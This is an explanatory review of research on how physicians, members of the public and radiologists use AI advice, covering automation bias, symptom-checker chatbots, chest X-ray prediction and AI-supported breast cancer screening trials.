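In most of these experiments the AI was usually right, so physicians lost points mainly when they ignored it. In a trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), researchers deliberately put errors into some of the AI's advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors in three of the six vignettes.

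In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors on only half of the vignettes, so if scores on the others were unaffected, the difference on those with errors was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

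Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. This probably explains part of the drop, but the trial had no group working without AI. Physicians given flawed advice were misled on three vignettes and also missed the good advice that the other group got on them, so the 14-point difference combines both effects. If unaided physicians would have struggled with those cases, the flawed advice itself lowered scores by less than 14 points.

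The trial's results can also be used to estimate how well these physicians reviewed AI advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and in 76.1% when half of the advice was flawed. If ChatGPT's leading diagnosis was always right in the error-free recommendations and always wrong in the flawed ones, then physicians changed 9.5% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones. Assuming they did equally well on the three vignettes with error-free advice in the flawed set, they must have corrected about 62% of the wrong diagnoses in the other three to average 76.1%.

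In the notation of the override formula, *c* is about 0.62 and *s* about 0.095. The AI alone would have scored 50%, so the physicians' review raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. At the same override rates, review would lower accuracy if the AI were right more than about 87% of the time, because harmful overrides would then outnumber corrective ones. Below that threshold, review would raise accuracy.

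The estimate is rough because it comes from 44 people and six vignettes, and using the researchers' adjusted difference would put *c* closer to 0.54. Physicians would probably also behave differently with a system that made fewer mistakes. They might trust it more, which would lower both rates.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested whether physicians review AI advice better when they are warned which answers to doubt. In the trial, 72 trained physicians worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings were averages from three other language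 models, so these physicians also relied on AI for part of the checking.

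## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms

About one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Unlike the physicians in the earlier trials, most of these people have no training in which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help them. Three language models given the full text of each medical scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models about these scenarios named one in less than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

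### The Oxford study

The University of Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults through the online platform Prolific between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. Participants read one or two of ten scenarios, each describing an illness as if it were their own. The conditions ranged from the common cold to pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Every scenario included unnecessary details, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

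Participants chose a level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario. Participants also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to their choice. Four other doctors had supplied lists of relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list.

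The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searched the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. After registering their plan for the human experiment, the researchers added an AI-alone arm, in which they gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same questions as the participants.

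The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that the control group succeeded in no more than about 48% of cases. The teams therefore showed neither augmentation nor synergy. But the control group could use the internet, so the result shows that these chatbots were worse than the tools people already had, not worse than no help at all.

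Chatbot users chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3%, with 64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3. Llama 3's score was not significantly higher than that of its users. Someone who copied GPT-4o's answer every time would still have chosen the wrong level of care in more than a third of cases. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

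The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions because it did not penalize wrong guesses. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances of a match. As in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, some of the AI's lead could come from more thorough answers.

### Where the accuracy was lost

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions the chatbot mentioned. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared in the AI's answer to the full scenario, in its conversation with a user, and in the user's final answer.

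| Model | AI alone (%) | Conversation (%) | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | under 34.5 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | under 34.5 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | under 34.5 |

On average, the rate fell about 26 percentage points, from 95% with the full scenario to 69% in the conversation. It fell at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer, so more than half of the loss occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

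To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes a participant with a gallstones scenario who told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour. The participant left out important details, including where the pain was and how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

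The models also made mistakes with the information they received. In two transcripts, the chatbot gave a correct answer, then added incorrect ones after the user gave more details. In two others, its answer focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two users described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache, which are symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the user who wrote "worst headache ever" was advised to go to hospital, while the one who wrote "terrible" was advised to lie down in a dark room.

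When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, no more than about half of users included one in their final answer. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance. This resembles the indiscriminate overriding in the fake-review experiment. Some users may not have judged the suggestions at all. A GP who co-wrote the study says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

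With only 30 transcripts, the researchers could not measure how common each kind of mistake was, but they did see some users steer the conversation away from a chatbot's errors.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark for people, but their scores barely correlated with how well users did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

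An exam question gives the model the relevant findings in clinical language and a short list of possible answers. The model doesn't have to draw facts out of a confused patient, and nobody has to understand its reply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between reasoning about a prepared case and helping to assemble one.

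Simulated patients seem more realistic because they hold a conversation. The researchers gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

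The simulations overestimated people's success and did not reliably show which scenarios people found difficult. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship with the human scores, and those for choosing a level of care had only a weak one. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

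Research outside medicine suggests why simulated users do too well. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start and tolerated the AI system's mistakes. The system succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Only 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

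Simulated patients can be poor substitutes for people even when their clinical content is accurate. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with human actors playing patients with respiratory problems. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed from the actors in conversational style and emotional expression. The transcripts in the Oxford study suggest that style matters, since an incomplete opening message or a single adjective could change the advice.

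### What an autonomous system would also lose

Like the AI-alone scores in the physician trials, the 95% comes from cases that doctors had already written up. An autonomous medical chatbot would have to get the facts from the same untrained people, so it would lose some accuracy too. On this view, the difference between 95% and 34.5% mostly reflects how hard it is to get information from patients, not the harm done by letting them make the final decision.

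The conversation scores allow a partial test of this objection. If a program had submitted every condition the chatbot mentioned to each user, it would have scored about 69%. That is a more realistic estimate for AI alone than 95%, and it is still about twice the users' score. The marginal value of the users' final judgement would then be about −34 points instead of −60. The objection therefore explains the 26 points lost before the chatbot's suggestions appeared, but not the larger loss afterwards.

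Even −34 may overstate the harm done by users' judgement. The chatbots mentioned about two irrelevant conditions for every relevant one, and the study's scoring has no penalty for submitting the whole list, whereas a real patient would have to decide what to do about it. Removing the user's right to decide would also not prevent every loss after the conversation, because a patient told by an autonomous system to go to the emergency department still has to understand the advice and go. The breakdown covers only how well users named conditions. For the level of care, the AI's whole lead over its users was about 13 points, and the study doesn't divide that lead between missing information and rejected advice.

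The participants were also describing somebody else's illness. Ethan Goh, the first author of the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, told the New York Times that people may use chatbots differently when the symptoms are their own. A real patient knows where it hurts and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may be frightened or in pain. The researchers accept that written scenarios leave out this stress and urgency, and the study can't show whether real patients would do better or worse.

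The 26-point loss also depends on which questions the chatbot asks. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms are important. Bean asked the New York Times whether it is really the user's responsibility to know "which symptoms to highlight" or partly the model's responsibility to ask.

### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

The three models in the Oxford study are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are significantly better at answering health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. Both claims come from the company's own data. No one appears to have published a repeat of the full study with newer models, although the Oxford researchers plan a similar one in other countries and languages.

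The GP who co-wrote the Oxford study replies that tests of newer systems show the same problems. One such test, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, examined ChatGPT Health. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department for more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) questions how much of this failure came from the test's exam-style prompts. Both tests used written prompts without recruited users, so they don't show whether people now get more from a chatbot than they did in 2024.

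The closest large test of a different interface is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, two asked the standard questions doctors use to take a history, and two chose their own questions. Some participants also reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions.

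All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, by an average of 27.57%. The versions with standard questions scored 77.5% and those that chose their own scored 72.1%, but this difference was not significant. The user-led version scored about 59% if the 27.57% is a relative increase, or about 47% if it is in percentage points. Either way, some of the information loss in the Oxford study probably occurred because the chatbots let users decide what to mention.

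These percentages aren't directly comparable with the Oxford scores, because the patients, conditions and scoring were different, and some of the reported diagnoses may have been wrong. Breda and colleagues also scored the chatbot's suggestions rather than participants' conclusions, so their results bear on whether users give the chatbot enough information, but not on whether they accept a correct answer. Users may welcome being asked questions. Participants in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) preferred a chatbot that asked for context, though that research measured their ratings and not their accuracy.

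Google's researchers have also tested a chatbot that interviews patients before a clinic visit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 98 patients at a Boston primary care clinic used it up to five days before an appointment. Its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interviews improved the patients' diagnoses.

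## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

Image classifiers avoid most of the problems that can arise before a chatbot answers a patient, because the AI sees the same X-ray as the radiologist and its answer is a probability. If the radiologist also gives a probability, researchers can measure how much the AI's answer changed it and how much it should have changed. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

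Agarwal and colleagues released the study in 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates working papers without peer review. They revised it in November 2025 and August 2026.

### The design

The cases were 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each finding on a list. Radiologists usually also have a clinical history, consisting of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. If an X-ray shows an opaque patch on a lung, which could be fluid, pus or blood, a history of persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

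The researchers varied the AI predictions and the history separately, which gave four conditions:

- the X-ray only
- the X-ray and the clinical history
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions
- the X-ray with both.

The history was private information, so the design measures what such information is worth, which the trials built on written cases could not do.

Most participants (159) read 60 cases each, 15 per condition, and never saw a case twice. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 cases in every condition, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. The last 35 read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it, so any improvement could also come from reading the cases a second time. Results were similar across the three groups.

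For each finding, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Most chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors mainly order follow-up tests for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

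### Whether the AI was the better partner

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect reading gives 1. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading scored 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. Synergy was therefore possible if people could combine the evidence as well as the formula did.

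The 78% figure depends heavily on using the panel as the standard. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of the other participants, the AI was only at the 43rd or 48th percentile, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. That average may be a worse standard, since radiologists score better against it if they share their colleagues' habits, and the Mount Sinai specialists on the panel had more expertise. Still, the 78% figure overstates how certain we can be that the AI was better than a typical radiologist.

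### What the predictions and the history changed

The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, scored as 0 or 1. When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their average error was 0.226. Adding AI predictions increased it by 0.003 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.005 to 0.011), while adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Providing both had no detectable effect beyond their separate effects.

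When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. They also took about 4% longer per case.

On average, the AI predictions did not change radiologists' accuracy, because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure without AI, and got worse on cases where they had been confident that nothing was there. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it groups cases by the radiologists' own earlier readings, and an unusually good reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one with or without AI. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

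The finding that AI predictions did not help holds up fairly well when radiologists are judged against other standards. AI access made them slightly worse when the standard was the participants' average opinion instead of the panel's, but about 3% better when it was the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict.

The benefit of clinical history is less certain. The Mount Sinai specialists had also read the history, so anyone who used it in the same way moved closer to their verdict. When the standard was instead the readings of participants who had not seen the history, the history gave no benefit. This doesn't show that the history was useless, because radiologists can't get credit under that standard for something that only the history reveals. But the 4% gain counts as a gain only if the specialists used the history correctly, and the estimate was smaller and not significant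 on the cases where the panel's verdict was clearest.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To explain why accurate predictions did not help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence using Bayes' rule. Under this rule, each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by a factor.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The AI then gives a signal that is nine times as common in patients with the finding. If the signal is independent of her reading, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

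The radiologist can go wrong by giving the AI too little weight. If she halves its weight on the logarithmic scale, she multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, instead of 9, and ends at odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

She can also mistakenly treat the AI's signal as independent of her own. They looked at the same X-ray, so the AI may have reacted to the same shadow. If its signal already contains everything in her reading, the two together multiply the odds by 9, not 27. The correct answer is then 50%, and 75% is overconfident because it counts the shadow twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and the researchers use a broader version that they call signal dependence neglect.

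In this example the two mistakes cancel out, because a radiologist who counts the shadow twice but halves the AI's weight arrives at the correct 50%. In other cases, ignoring the overlap moves her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts the probability of a finding at 50%, and the AI usually gives 60% on X-rays that look this suspicious, but this time it gives 30%. She should lower her estimate, because the AI's prediction is lower than usual for such images. But if she ignores the overlap, she raises it, because 30% is well above the 10% base rate and so looks like evidence for the finding.

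Giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot by itself make a radiologist's assessments worse. If she weighs her own reading correctly, she adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so seeing the prediction never leaves her worse off. The radiologists did get worse when the AI was uncertain, so the researchers needed a second mistake to explain the results.

They estimated both mistakes with this equation, using the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without AI:

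log-odds with AI = *b* × (log of the AI's evidence factor) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and accounts for the overlap when calculating the AI's factor. The best-fitting version did not account for the overlap and had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. With those weights, the AI's factor of 9 counts as about 1.8, and the radiologist in the first example would report about 40%.

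When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them. This matches a prediction specific to correlation neglect. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that they feared being sued for a missed diagnosis. That fear would make them willing to raise an estimate but never to lower one.

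The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for correlation neglect. The equation assumes that radiologists' stated probabilities are accurate, but some people say 90% when they are right 70% of the time. After the researchers corrected for this, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. Radiologists then gave the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own, although both weights were below 1. The version that ignored the overlap still fitted best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

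### Why the researchers would divide the cases

Showing the prediction to every radiologist did not help, so Agarwal and colleagues simulated a system that a hospital could use instead. For each case, the system uses the AI's prediction to choose between the AI alone, a radiologist who does not see the prediction and a radiologist who does. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and estimated from the participants' follow-up decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

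Radiologists assisted by AI were rarely the best choice. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction improved radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still and took none of their time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them less accurate. The best policy was therefore to have the AI decide some cases and radiologists decide most of the others without AI assistance.

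The share of cases that go to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss cost enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, but in most of those they would not see the AI's prediction. This policy exists only because radiologists make mistakes in combining evidence. Radiologists who made no such mistakes would see the prediction in every case they took. If a miss cost $10,000, the AI alone would then decide only 21% of cases, those where a radiologist would have agreed with it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend delegation "unless these mistakes can be corrected".

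The simulation handles each finding separately, which makes delegation look easier than it would be in a hospital. A radiologist normally reports on the whole X-ray, so if she still has to check it for a rib fracture, letting the AI rule out an opacity saves her little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI had kept the easy cases, but the experiment did not test this. Breast screening programmes have since tested ways of dividing the work between radiologists and AI with real patients.

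### Which radiologists gained

The average effect was close to zero, but 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could show the predictions only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to identify them using data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment and all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions.

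The effect of AI access on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease on a 100-point scale. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict, individually or in combination, who benefited. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than stronger ones, and those who were better without AI mostly remained better with it.

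The result on skill contradicts a common belief that AI mainly helps weaker performers, and Yu and colleagues show how a study could support that belief by accident. A radiologist who has bad luck on her unaided cases will look unskilled, and she will seem to improve with AI when her luck returns to normal. The researchers found a strong link between skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

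The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 readings. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell good predictions from bad ones. This is plausible, but the result doesn't prove it, because even an ideal reader would do worse when a usually reliable AI is badly wrong.

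*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and found that they gained more from AI if they were less accurate without it and if they were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. Calibration alone did not predict the gain, but among equally accurate radiologists, a one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration went with an extra gain of 0.5 percentage points. One possible explanation is that people who know how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to listen to the AI.

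But the evidence for it is thin. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues used. The measure of accuracy is also crude. Radiologists matched the panel on 90.1% of yes-or-no calls without AI and 90.6% with it. Because most findings are absent from most X-rays, a reader who called every finding absent would have matched the panel roughly 94% of the time, based on how often the panel found each one. The gain of half a percentage point could therefore mean fewer false alarms and no improvement in spotting disease.

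### Would the result hold in a hospital?

No patient's health depended on these readings, and the participants knew that the cases were old. Agarwal and colleagues reply that their radiologists agreed with the Mount Sinai panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for patient care. They also offered some participants a $120 reward for accuracy, which made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the participants were trying, but weaker evidence of how they would treat the AI's advice if ignoring it could mean missing a cancer or being sued.

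A more serious objection is that participants had little experience with the tool. About 60% had used AI in radiology before, and all participants saw 50 example X-rays with CheXpert's predictions and had to pass a quiz about the tool. But they would have learned more about where it fails by working with it for a year.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists interpreting more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism. At first they rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged as positive, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all of them. Experience changed how much radiologists followed the AI, so the low weight on AI predictions that Agarwal and colleagues estimated may not be permanent.

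Greater agreement with the AI does not show that the radiologists became more accurate, because they may have learned when to trust the tool or stopped checking it so carefully. Patient mortality did not change. In some cases, radiologists diagnosed an embolism when the AI had found none. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no embolism. Many of the overrides may have been mistakes, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots.

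*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether telling radiologists how well an AI performs helps them use it to diagnose prostate cancer. The radiologists first diagnosed MRI scans on their own, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, because they rejected too much of its advice. After a break, the same radiologists learned how accurate they had been with and without the AI, and how accurate the AI had been alone. This time they saw the AI's prediction before forming their own opinion. They followed it more often, but they did not improve significantly and still did worse than the AI alone. The combined answers of several radiologists using the AI were better than the AI's alone, but this approach requires several radiologists per scan.

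CheXpert is also an old algorithm, from 2019, and it gave radiologists only probabilities, without marking where on the image it found something. Other studies of chest imaging have found that AI helps. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a 2021 review of research on CT and chest X-rays, concluded that readers generally did better with AI than without it. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists scored 597 on average without AI and 619 with it. But they always read the AI-assisted X-rays second, and these were different images from the first set, so practice or easier cases could explain the gain.

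*Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* had a better design. Twelve physicians read the same 230 X-rays with and without a commercial AI system, four weeks apart. Their average AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with the system. The system alone scored 0.867, but on the full set of 6,006 patients, so these scores don't show whether physicians using the system outperformed it alone.

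These studies suggest that AI predictions probably help radiologists at least some of the time, but they are much weaker evidence of synergy. A more accurate system would mislead radiologists less often, so the teams should improve. But radiologists who gave the AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight would get only part of the benefit, while the AI alone would get all of it. The AI's lead over the team would therefore grow, unless the radiologists came to rely more on the better system, as those in the embolism study did with theirs.

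## Breast cancer screening, where AI and radiologists divide the work

Breast screening programmes have tried a partial version of the delegation that the chest X-ray researchers recommended, with much more encouraging results. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. In PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, AI-supported screening found about 18% more cancers. Both studies show augmentation, but neither had an AI-only arm, so evidence on synergy has to come from other studies.

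### Double reading and the places for AI

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a group of radiologists discusses the case at a consensus conference and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Of every 1,000 women in PRAIM, about 118 had their mammograms discussed at a conference, 42 returned for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

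AI can enter this process in several ways:

- Second reader: the AI replaces one of the two radiologists, and people settle any disagreement between it and the other one.
- Triage: the AI scores each mammogram first, and the score determines whether two radiologists, one or none will read it.
- Safety net: a radiologist reads first, and the software warns her only if she calls a mammogram normal that it rates as highly suspicious.

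*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations. Using AI as the second reader halved the number of first readings, but it often created more disagreements for people to settle. In one Australian simulation, the number of these cases roughly quadrupled. Triage reduced first readings by 44% to 70% and recalls by 11%. The number of cancers found did not change significantly, partly because the researchers set their triage thresholds to preserve detection. Most of the 13 studies were simulations on old mammograms, which makes the two large studies with real patients more important.

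### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. A commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas.

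The table combines the screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
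| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765). One radiologist read most of the AI group's mammograms, so a radiologist with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it.

Interval cancers are a tougher test of screening, because finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents some from turning up later at a worse stage. The final results, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard. According to ecancer's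 *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval also includes no effect or a small increase.

The counts also raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 interval cancers in that time. Standard screening might have caught many of the rest at a later round, when they were larger. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers are the main concern for overdiagnosis, although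 about half of the extra ones were high-grade.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The increase doesn't settle the question, because an overdiagnosed cancer also counts as found.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the trial provides no direct evidence about AI alone. Jessie Gommers, first author on the final results paper, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

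### The German study

In the PRAIM study, an AI system from the German company Vara combined triage with a safety net. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The system labelled 57% of the mammograms as normal, and its safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5%. It gave no result for the rest. Radiologists still had to read the mammograms labelled normal, and they made every final decision.

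After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, not a significant difference.

These results depend more on statistical adjustment than a randomised trial's would. The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" labels when they chose. Some read the labelled mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the others, which moved cancers into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and compare examinations with similar readers and the same AI label. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer together (6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000), and the AI group had a higher recall rate (44.5 compared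 with 38.4 per 1,000). When the researchers tested their method on a fake intervention that should have had no effect, it gave a reassuringly small difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate bias. Vara employed some of the researchers.

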